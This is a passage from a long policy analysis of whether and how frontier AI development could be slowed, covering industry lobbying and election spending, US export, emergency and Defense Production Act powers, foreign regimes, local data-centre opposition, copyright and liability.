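These six companies paid for 324 lobbyists, in a Congress of 535 members. Their total lobbying spending is close to the $19.68 million that The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* reports for the eight largest defence contractors. Nvidia's share is small, but Issue One notes that Huang also holds an advisory post in the Trump administration, as do Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Andreessen.

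POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that combined lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia rose 23% in the third quarter, just as company leaders began asking for a slower pace. The increase doesn't show whether they lobbied for or against a slowdown, because lobbying disclosures list the subjects a company raised but not the side it took. Their spending had also already been rising for years.

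The companies' own requests are better evidence. They approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By "moat-digging," the administration meant an attempt to keep competitors out. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), published four days after Amodei's first essay, reported that some senators had already tried to get an exemption into law. A month later, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that the companies had lobbied on the subject in the third quarter.

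Some lobbying did follow the appeals, but it was mainly for an exemption that would let companies slow down without obliging any of them to. Lobbying for a binding limit is much less evident. In the spring Anthropic had concentrated on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and its leaked draft bill contained nothing like a waiting period. OpenAI's position is even less clear. Sam Altman endorsed pacing, while the company's president, Greg Brockman, was among the biggest donors to the main election fund opposing strict AI rules.

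### What the election money bought

That fund is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, groups that may spend without limit on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that it started in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each.

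A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, though not necessarily slower frontier development. Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Amodei gave the network $1 million, and Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). The restriction may not matter much, because Anthropic's money can pay for the nonprofit's other work and free other donations for campaigns. The nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to one of the network's super PACs in a single reporting period (Axios, 2026, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*). In *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, Transformer criticises the safety side for hiding some of its donors.

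AI super PACs spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections, of which nearly $28 million came from groups that want fewer rules, according to a tracker cited in *AI and Crypto’s Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly* (Gil, 2026). *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) puts the total at $79 million. On either count, the safety side seems to have outspent its opponents. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which is wrong at least for these elections.

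The table gives some of the races, with results from Stan and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI money | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher | Stan |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's affiliates: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost | Stan |
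| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost | White |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost the general election | White |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary. Guardrails Alliance, a safety group: $612,000 against her, in the general election | Buckhout won the primary and lost the general election | White |

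Leading the Future spent heavily in New York to punish a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and it could call the co-author's defeat a victory. But Lasher, who won, also campaigned on AI safety, so one advocate of regulation replaced another. In South Carolina, Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", which suggests that support from the AI industry had become a liability. Her defeat is weaker evidence of this than it seems, though, because Democrats won both chambers of Congress that night and Republicans lost for many other reasons.

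Election results also don't show what donors may gain by backing candidates who are going to win anyway. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* reported that Leading the Future's Republican arm had also spent more than $1.2 million on two Texas primaries that were never close. White argues that such spending buys or rewards the winners' loyalty. That loyalty might matter in a committee vote years later, but it is hard to measure. Altman, however, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

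The change of control in Congress may hurt opponents of a slowdown more than any single defeat. Speaker Johnson, who has ruled out a moratorium, will lose control of the House schedule in January. But Trump will still have his veto, and most leading Democrats have avoided endorsing a pause. Leading the Future also has just over $20 million left to spend.

### The cost of stopping

Even a government with no obligations to AI companies might hesitate to stop them, because so much of the economy depends on their spending. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for about 4% of US output in the first half of 2025 but 92% of its growth. The 92% figure overstates this dependence, because some of the money would have gone elsewhere without the AI boom. In October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion, which was about 8%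 of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If a pause had halved Nvidia's share price then, the index would have fallen about 4% even if no other share price had changed. Millions of Americans hold that index in their retirement savings.

The cost of a pause may rise each year because companies invest in data centres faster than the equipment loses value. Suppose they spend $100 billion in the first year and increase their spending by 50% each year, while the equipment loses a fifth of its original value annually. The unrecovered investment is then $100 billion in the first year, $230 billion in the second and $405 billion in the third. A pause in training would not destroy all of this. The cost of a pause would also fall if investors lost faith in AI and the boom collapsed, because much of the loss would already have happened.

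### Could governments lose the ability to slow AI?

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists economic dependence as one of 15 ways governments could lose the power to restrain AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, published the paper in August. Barnett starts from a plan for stopping dangerous training, in which states would ban training runs above a compute limit, move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that undermines the limit, and check one another's compliance. He then considers what could make the plan unworkable.

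The most serious technical threat is better algorithms. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If developers need 100,000 chips to make a dangerous model today, they would need only 100 after a little over six years at the slow rate, or after about 20 months at the fast one. Inspectors can find 100,000 chips far more easily than 100. Once a dangerous model exists, a few chips may be enough to run it, and no one knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Barnett considers such changes almost impossible to reverse.

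He also expects growing companies to lobby against restraint and a public that relies on AI to resist it, but he calls company influence reversible and public dependence difficult, though not impossible, to reverse. The evidence so far supports him on company influence, since money did not protect the industry's candidates in November. But it suggests he is wrong to expect resistance from a public that relies on AI, since most Americans still want AI slowed even though many already use chatbots.

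The wider claim would be weaker if algorithmic progress proved to be near the slow end of the range or to depend on large clusters, if engineers built chip monitoring that rival states trust, or if the supply of advanced chips stayed as concentrated as it is now. It would be harder to show that the window had already closed because, as Barnett admits, no one can identify the point of no return in advance.

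His claim is also about restraint strict enough to stop every dangerous project in the world. Much weaker restraint would be enough to delay the leading companies by some months, and a government could probably still impose it long after losing the power to stop every project.

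## Could a government stop frontier AI training under existing law?

No US statute clearly lets the president stop an American company from training a model on its own chips in its own data centre. But several statutes could delay the training, and in June 2026 the government showed how fast it can act against a company with foreign users and staff. A president can use these powers without a new law from Congress.

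### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in the week of 8 June. Fable 5 is a limited version of Mythos 5, which the company had offered to very few users because it feared what the model could do in a cyberattack. On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the letter, which said the company had to suspend access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

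Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that let the government vet advanced models for up to a month before release, but only if developers agreed. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) described the June letter as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

The letter cited national security but, according to Anthropic, did not specify the danger. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, publicly defended the government's position, saying that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government (reportedly Amazon) had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that could help someone build a working cyber weapon. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and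 had turned up a few minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a third explanation, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That claim rests on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it.

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs an export licence for a named item. The letter takes effect immediately, with no public consultation. In August 2022, Commerce sent one to Nvidia to restrict sales of certain chips to China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that these letters usually concern dealings with specific buyers. The letter to Anthropic, however, covered nearly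 every foreigner in the world.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cites. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other is a regulation on military intelligence work in a few listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It is hard to see how that regulation could justify cutting off a customer in Denmark, and the letter did not identify any military intelligence use.

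Commerce first relaxed the order by letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some users, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely. Anthropic had added safeguards by then, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Access to Fable returned worldwide the next day, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

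The order stopped people from using two finished models but did not prohibit Anthropic from training the next one. It may even have freed some chips for that work. Barring foreign employees from the two models could have slowed research a little, but only for 18 days.

### Is using a model an "export"?

The main legal criticism of the order is that a person who sends a question to a model and reads the answer has not received the model. A Fable user never sees the model's weights or source code. Under the export regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released". Harvard Law Review points out that Commerce itself has said potential access is not a release, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

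Commerce could answer that distillation lets a rival copy much of a model's ability from its answers. But a skilled programmer can also reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, and the regulations do not treat sharing finished programs with foreigners in the United States as an export. It would be odd if the possibility of copying were a reason to find an export for models but not for ordinary software.

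A narrower theory, which treats certain model answers as exports, looks stronger. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that explained how to build a controlled cyber weapon might itself be an export. Rozenshtein thinks this could arguably cover some of a model's outputs. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would then have to show that Anthropic's filters could not catch the dangerous outputs, which was the point in dispute. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

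These arguments made little difference in June. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later. Congress has also exempted export controls from the statute courts normally use to review agency decisions, so challengers have to argue that an order violates the Constitution or plainly exceeds the agency's powers. An order with a doubtful legal basis can therefore work for weeks if the company it targets obeys it.

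The next order of this kind might have less effect. Americans lost access to both models only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality, and a company that had verified its users' identities could keep serving Americans.

Hoefer raises the broader question of when the government would act again. Such orders will be rare if officials control only models that add to what an adversary can already do, but nearly every frontier model could qualify if any dangerous ability is enough. A government laboratory already tests models before release, but there is no published standard for which results lead to which restrictions. Frequent orders might make investors less willing to fund large training runs, though that would be a slow and unpredictable way to delay AI.

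### Five US powers and one training run

For a harder test of existing law, suppose an American company starts a large training run in Texas and the president wants to stop it. The company owns the data centre and the chips, all its staff are citizens or permanent residents, and nobody outside the company will use the model.

| Power | Trigger | What the government may order | How long it lasts | Likely challenge in court |
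|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | An export, or release of controlled technology to a foreigner | No transfer without a licence | Until Commerce lifts it | Nobody has exported anything |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad | A block on transactions or property in which foreigners have an interest | One year, renewable | The run has no foreign element |
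| Defense Production Act, Title I | The president finds the order necessary for national defence | Government contracts first; allocation of materials, services and facilities | Until withdrawn; the power expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it | The Act is for obtaining supplies, not for stopping work |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | The president proclaims war, a threat of war or another national emergency | Closure or government control of radio stations and certain devices | While the emergency lasts | A data centre is not such a device |
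| Federal contracts | The president finds that a rule makes government buying more economical and efficient | Safety conditions for contractors | As long as the contracts | The rule has too little to do with buying |

**Export controls** do not apply to this run, because nothing crosses a border and no foreigner sees the technology. They would apply if some of the staff were on temporary visas. Weights and training code are much closer to what the regulations call technology than a chatbot's answers are, so Commerce would have a fairly strong case for barring those employees from them. The company would then have to reassign their work, which might delay the run by a few days, or by months if they were the only people who understood a crucial system. Rozenshtein warns that such an order could remove the researchers needed to fix a dangerous model.

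**The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA)** gives the president wide control over dealings with foreigners once he has declared an emergency. Early in 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, holding that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports does not include taxing them. Orders that block a transaction are less affected, since the statute explicitly mentions blocking. But the ruling suggests that judges will not read the statute's other terms broadly enough to cover a domestic training run.

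Center for American Progress' *The White House* suggests one way around the problem. Most advanced chips come from abroad, so a model trained on them might be a threat with a substantial foreign source, even if an American company built it. The argument seems weak because the danger would come from what the company does with the chips. Nearly every computer in the country also contains foreign parts, so the same reasoning would give the president emergency power over most of American industry.

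The president would have a better chance of stopping the next shipment of chips. The statute directly covers importing processors from Taiwan because that is a transaction with foreigners. A ban could delay a larger successor to the run in Texas for as long as the president renewed the emergency, though it would not interrupt the run itself. He would still have to identify a foreign threat, such as the theft of American models, and explain why keeping chips out of the United States would help. The statute's exemption for "informational materials" might protect a model's outputs or even its weights, but it would hardly apply to processors.

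**The Defense Production Act** dates from the Korean War. Title I lets the president put government contracts ahead of all others and "allocate" materials, services and facilities. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the law to make Anthropic supply its models without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). Stopping a training run would be nearly the opposite use of the law, because Hegseth wanted to compel more use of a model.

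One method would be for the government to place a priority contract for computing in the same data centre, which the company would have to serve before its own training run. If the run used 100,000 chips and the government paid a hypothetical $3 per chip per hour, displacing it for 30 days would cost $216 million, which the Pentagon could afford. The order would need a genuine defence use for the computing, or a judge might call it a sham. By default, companies may also refuse orders for services they do not normally supply. A laboratory that never rents out its computers could object on that ground, but a cloud company that sells computing to the public would find that harder, and many laboratories train on rented machines.

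Allocation would be more direct. Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo written while President Biden's AI order was still in force, describes how Commerce might allocate scarce chips only to companies that met safety conditions, or order other companies to do different work first. The memo describes this as an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the law, and as unlikely. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise obtain it without serious disruption to the civilian market. Advanced chips probably are scarce, but a president who wanted to stop a dangerous model would be acting for a reason other than shortage.

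A company would probably obey under protest, because the Act carries criminal penalties, and within days ask a judge to suspend the order. It would rely on the major questions doctrine, under which courts want clear words from Congress before reading an old law to give the executive a vast new power. The government could reply that Congress wrote this law to direct the economy. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's language on allocation is broad enough to help the government, though presidents have barely used that power since the Korean War.

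The law's main powers are also due to lapse on 11 December 2026. The original date was 30 September, but a stopgap spending act extended it, as the Congressional Record (2026) shows. Trump signed the act on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). Congress let the powers lapse in October and November 2025, so another gap is possible. A House bill would renew them until 2031 but limit priority orders to declared emergencies and disasters. A committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April, but it had no Senate counterpart in August. The limit would not be very strict, because a president can declare a national emergency on his own judgement.

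Title VII of the same Act could help officials find a training run, though not stop it. Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on their training and safety tests. The Center for American Progress points out that it also lets officials inspect a company's records and premises.

**Section 606(c) of the Communications Act** lets the president close radio stations in an emergency. It also covers devices that emit electromagnetic radiation within a very wide range of frequencies, if they are suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles. Computers emit such radiation, and the Institute for Law & AI considers whether a data centre running AI that can help with navigation might qualify, but doubts that courts would agree. Congress was worried about enemy aircraft navigating by American radio signals, a concern that fits data centres poorly. If an AI system were actively attacking the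 country, officials might use the section anyway and defend its legality later.

The president could apply milder pressure through **federal contracts**, by requiring every AI contractor to have its training plans reviewed and forbidding contractors to buy from companies that refused review. Courts usually require only a reasonably close connection between such a rule and efficient procurement. But three federal appeals courts blocked Biden's requirement that contractors' employees be vaccinated against COVID-19, and one of them relied on the major questions doctrine.

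A company can also give up government work. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms in early 2026, and the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk". A few months later, Anthropic released its most powerful models yet. The dispute was about military uses rather than training, but it suggests that losing government business would not by itself stop a frontier developer. The threat of losing that business might work better on Microsoft or Google, which sell the government many products besides AI.

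The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models in settlements over illegally collected data. To stop a training run, it would have to show that the run was likely to cause consumers substantial injury, which is difficult before anyone has used the model. Its cases also tend to take far longer than a training run.

### Protecting companies that slow down together

Even if a president could not order a company to stop training, he or she might still help several companies agree to stop. Antitrust law is an obstacle because a joint pause looks like a cartel. A promise from officials not to prosecute would not remove the risk, since customers could still sue and, if they won, collect three times their losses, and a later administration could still bring charges over the agreement.

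Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president approve "voluntary agreements" between companies to help provide for the national defence. Companies that follow such an agreement have a defence against civil and criminal antitrust suits, including suits under state law. The Institute for Law & AI says companies could use these agreements to pause, or to set how fast their training runs should grow. "National defence" includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an agreement to delay models that could attack power grids might well qualify.

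Before officials and companies can draft the agreement, the president, or an official acting for him, must find a possible direct threat to national defence or preparedness. The drafting takes place at supervised meetings. The attorney general, after consulting the head of the Federal Trade Commission, must certify that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. An approved agreement can last five years. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency took about three months after its public meeting to complete an agreement on pandemic medical supplies, so a pause drafted this way would probably not start within days of a crisis.

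This part of the Act will not lapse on 11 December. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists section 708 among the few provisions with no expiry date. The companies that lobbied Congress in the autumn for an antitrust exemption could therefore get one without a new law if the president approved. His administration has called their request "moat-digging", so the main obstacle for now is political.

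An agreement would have other gaps. Companies that stayed out could keep training, and members could leave. The American defence would not protect anyone from European competition law, which also forbids rivals to limit output together. But the defence would address the reason companies most often give for being unable to slow down jointly, and a company that refused to sign would find it harder to keep giving that reason.

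### Europe, Britain and China

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission clearer powers over models than any American agency has. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, order its developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold of 10^25 operations, so the Commission may learn of a model before its training ends. But the Act exempts research and development on models not yet on the market, so the Commission could not directly stop a training run, even one in France.

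The British government could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to stop a training run on its own territory. The Act lets ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, provided the need is urgent and existing law is inadequate. The regulations can prohibit specified activities and allow the government to take property. Parliament has to approve them within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. A court can strike them down. No government has used this part of the Act, even during the pandemic. Google DeepMind could presumably continue a run in data centres abroad.

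China's government has fewer legal obstacles than any of these. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and exempt research that stays inside a company, so they have the same gap as the European law. In practice, though, regulators can summon a company's managers and tell them to stop, and courts very rarely overrule the central government. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. From July 2021 they approved no new video games for about nine months. A pause on frontier training could start just as abruptly and last as long as the leadership wanted.

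### Days, months or longer

The US government could delay a training run by days or weeks with almost any plausible order, because companies tend to obey first and sue afterwards. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled 55 days later that he had no power to do so. An order against a training run might last about as long, or only a few days if a judge suspended it immediately. An is-informed letter could start the delay fastest if the company had foreign staff, and section 606(c) would be a last resort if it had none.

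Delaying training for several months would need a stronger legal basis. A priority contract for computing power is probably the best candidate, if Congress renews Title I and the government has a real use for that computing power. Conditions on federal contracts could also delay some companies by months, but officials would need time to write them, and a company willing to lose its federal business could ignore them.

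To delay training for a year or more, the president would need either the companies' cooperation or control over their chip supply. A voluntary agreement under section 708 could last five years and would be the hardest of these measures to overturn in court, since the companies most affected would have signed it. A ban on importing advanced chips could last as long if renewed every year, but it would do enormous economic damage and leave existing data centres running. The president would almost certainly need a new law to stop an unwilling American company from training for a year on chips it already owned.

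## Can AI be slowed through electricity, planning permission, copyright and liability?

A county board can refuse permission for a data centre to house new AI chips, even though a president may be unable to stop a company from training a model on chips it already owns. A large data centre needs suitably zoned land, a connection to the electricity grid and usually permits for water and backup generators. Because the developer needs every approval, an opponent can stop the project by blocking any one of them. In Congress, by contrast, supporters of a pause have to win at every stage.

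Opponents of a data centre don't have to agree about AI. Some may worry about their wells, others about electricity bills or superintelligence, and they can all vote the same way. Lawsuits don't need political agreement either, because a judge has to deal with an author's claim over a pirated book, whereas a committee chairman can ignore a bill for years.

A local veto covers only one site. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, so a company that one county turns away can try another.

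### Opposition to data centres

In its late May poll, YouGov found that 60% of Americans would oppose a data centre in their community and 24% would support one. Even among Republicans, 52% were opposed. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) puts opposition at 49% and support at 21%, with 30% neutral. In both polls, about seven in ten of those who took a side were opposed.

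On 3 November, voters backed restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to a Ballotpedia count reported in *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026). Five communities banned data centres outright, 12 measures imposed partial bans, and three communities in Maine approved six-month moratoria. Citizens initiated more than half of the measures, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). Places that hold such votes often have a developer already seeking to build there, so the margins probably overstate opposition elsewhere.

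*Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This seems inconsistent with AI ranking last among 13 issues in September. One reason may be that mentioning data centres makes voters think of electricity bills, which most people care about more than frontier AI.

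State governments have been more cautious than towns. *'I wouldn't call it panic'* (Long and Webb, 2026) reported that by mid-July lawmakers in 15 states had proposed moratoria, but only Maine and New York had sent one to a governor, and neither governor had signed. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed the bill.

In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul instead issued an executive order pausing state environmental permits for data centers able to use 50 megawatts or more until officials finish a study of their effects (Foley, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026). Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order has no deadline. The legislature's version would have started at 20 megawatts (North Dakota Legislature, 2026). In early December, campaigners were still pressing Hochul to sign a stricter bill. Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data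 Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026) reported that it was on its way to her desk.

Texas matters more for frontier AI because OpenAI and others have put some of their largest sites there. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, halted new data-centre connections to the state's main grid until its operator had audited every project in the queue. The queue holds more than 1,800 projects totalling 474 gigawatts (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and the total is more than five times the grid's peak demand in 2023. Developers often apply in several places for a single project, so most of the projects in the queue will never be built.

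BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data-centre load and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). But Abbott had not banned construction, and existing sites could carry on (Bavto, 2026, *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT*). By 18 November the state's environmental regulators were reviewing data-centre permits again (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). The next halt could last longer, since the incoming governors of Texas, Georgia and Maine have all called for pauses (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

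### How much has opposition delayed?

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. Most were probably delayed rather than blocked. In February the research firm Sightline Climate had recorded only nine cancelled projects, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Some cancellations since then have been large. In July a developer abandoned a 2,100-acre project near the Manassas battlefield in Virginia after years of protests and lawsuits, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

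Sightline also expected 30% to 50% of the 140 projects due in 2026, which would use 16 gigawatts in total, to open late or never. If those projects were of average size, they would account for about 5 to 8 gigawatts. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists opposition among the causes, along with shortages of power and grid equipment. Only part of the delay counts as deliberate, because nobody chose those shortages.

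Meanwhile, data center developers had a record 7,481 megawatts under construction in the main North American markets in the first half of 2026, a quarter more than a year earlier, and operating capacity had grown by a third, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* (2026). A site under construction in June 2026 usually got its permits well before the backlash peaked, so these figures don't show that the opposition failed. Any large effect of the moratoria should appear in data center openings in 2027 and 2028.

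### One large site, one year late

Suppose a leading company's data centres use 4 gigawatts at the start of a year, and it plans to double that to 8 by the end. One of its new 1-gigawatt sites is delayed by a year. The table uses electricity as a stand-in for compute and assumes steady growth. The numbers are invented, though OpenAI and its partners did plan a site of about 1 gigawatt at Abilene in Texas.

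| Share of the site's chips that the company houses elsewhere | Capacity at year's end | Shortfall | Time behind plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 GW | 12.5% | about 10 weeks |
| 60% | 7.6 GW | 5% | about 4 weeks |
| 90% | 7.9 GW | about 1% | about 1 week |

The company would probably find room elsewhere for a good share of the chips. It will usually have ordered them already, and it can rent space, expand another site or bring in its own gas turbines, as Elon Musk's xAI did in Memphis. But only 1.4% of space in the main markets is vacant, so 90% looks optimistic.

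A ten-week shortfall in compute would delay new models by less than ten weeks, since algorithms would keep improving. The company could also free up compute for research by serving fewer customers. The delay would be longer if the late site was meant to hold the company's biggest training run. A run that takes three months on 1 gigawatt of chips would take five months on 0.6 gigawatts, unless the company could split it between sites.

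If every new site were delayed by a year, the company would finish the year with 4 gigawatts, a full year behind. So planning refusals could cause a serious slowdown, but only if they spread to nearly all the places with spare power.

Some of those places are abroad. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022. Developers went across the strait to Johor in Malaysia, which within a few years had one of the largest clusters in South-East Asia. American companies have similar options in the Gulf, where the United Arab Emirates is building a campus planned for 5 gigawatts. The US government could block much of this move abroad by refusing export licences for the chips, but a county board has no such power.

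### Copyright

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it under copyright. In the United States their main defence is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges consider, among other things, how far the new use transforms the work and whether it damages the market for the original.

Three copyright rulings in 2025 set the early pattern. In February, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used summaries from Thomson Reuters to train a competing legal search tool. In June, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but had no right to build a library of more than seven million pirated ones. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not shown that they lost sales. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases,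 since a model might flood the market with competing books. The Supreme Court has not settled the matter.

Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books. The law allows up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully copies, so the worst possible verdict was about $72 billion, which could have ruined the company. Anthropic could afford the settlement, having raised $13 billion from investors that same month. It promised to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to delete or retrain any model.

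None of these rulings or settlements is known to have stopped or delayed a frontier training run. Copyright claims have so far done the most damage to the least dangerous companies. The clearest example is Ross, which shut down in 2021, years before the ruling, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. Udio, a small company whose software generates songs, abruptly stopped letting users download their music after it settled with Universal Music in 2025.

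A court could do more to slow a developer, because copyright law lets judges order the destruction of infringing copies. *The New York Times* asked for that remedy against OpenAI's models in 2023. A developer that lost its best model would need months to train another. But judges don't have to issue such orders, and they would hesitate to destroy a product that millions of people use when they could award money instead. The developer could also retrain in Japan or Singapore, whose copyright laws are much more permissive. Getty Images dropped its main claim about training in a British case against Stability AI because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain.

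### Liability and insurance

Negligence law requires a victim to prove that a developer failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes the developer pay for the harm however careful it was. American courts already apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. If they applied it to frontier AI, a developer would gain from any precaution, including a delay, that cost less than the damages it could expect to avoid.

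Liability works badly for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion of damage, and its developer could pay at most $500 billion. Another six months of testing would cost $8 billion and halve the risk. The testing would reduce the expected damage to the public by $25 billion but the developer's expected bill by only $2.5 billion, so the developer would release the model without it.

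As a remedy, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that when a smaller accident reveals the same kind of danger, courts should add punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have happened. In the example, the harm the developer could not pay for has an expected value of $45 billion. If one such model in ten causes such an accident, the court would have to add $450 billion each time to make the developer face the full risk. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which would limit them to about $9 billion after an accident that did $1 billion of harm.

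Legislators could also require developers to buy insurance before training or releasing a model. Insurers would then inspect the work and charge more for dangerous projects. If no insurer would sell enough cover, the requirement would amount to a moratorium that lasted until one did. Legislators might then cap developers' liability so that work could continue. Congress did this for nuclear operators in 1957, after private insurers would not cover a severe reactor accident, and the cap let the operators build. AI may face a similar shortage of cover, since several insurers sought permission in 2025 to exclude it from ordinary business policies.

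Existing proposals are milder than Weil's. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in September 2025 that would let people sue over defective AI products. The European Commission dropped a separate plan for AI liability that year, but a wider EU directive applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, and victims of a defect do not have to prove carelessness. In most cases a developer can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. This defence is generous to AI developers because they understand their own technology poorly.

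Lawsuits have changed products more than they have slowed development. In May 2025 a federal judge let a mother sue Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. The company barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025 and settled in January 2026. A frontier developer could make similar changes without postponing its next model.

David Sacks, Amodei and others who reject some stricter measures support liability, which makes it a plausible compromise in Washington, though probably in a form that wouldn't slow development.

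### Size, aim, displacement and reversal

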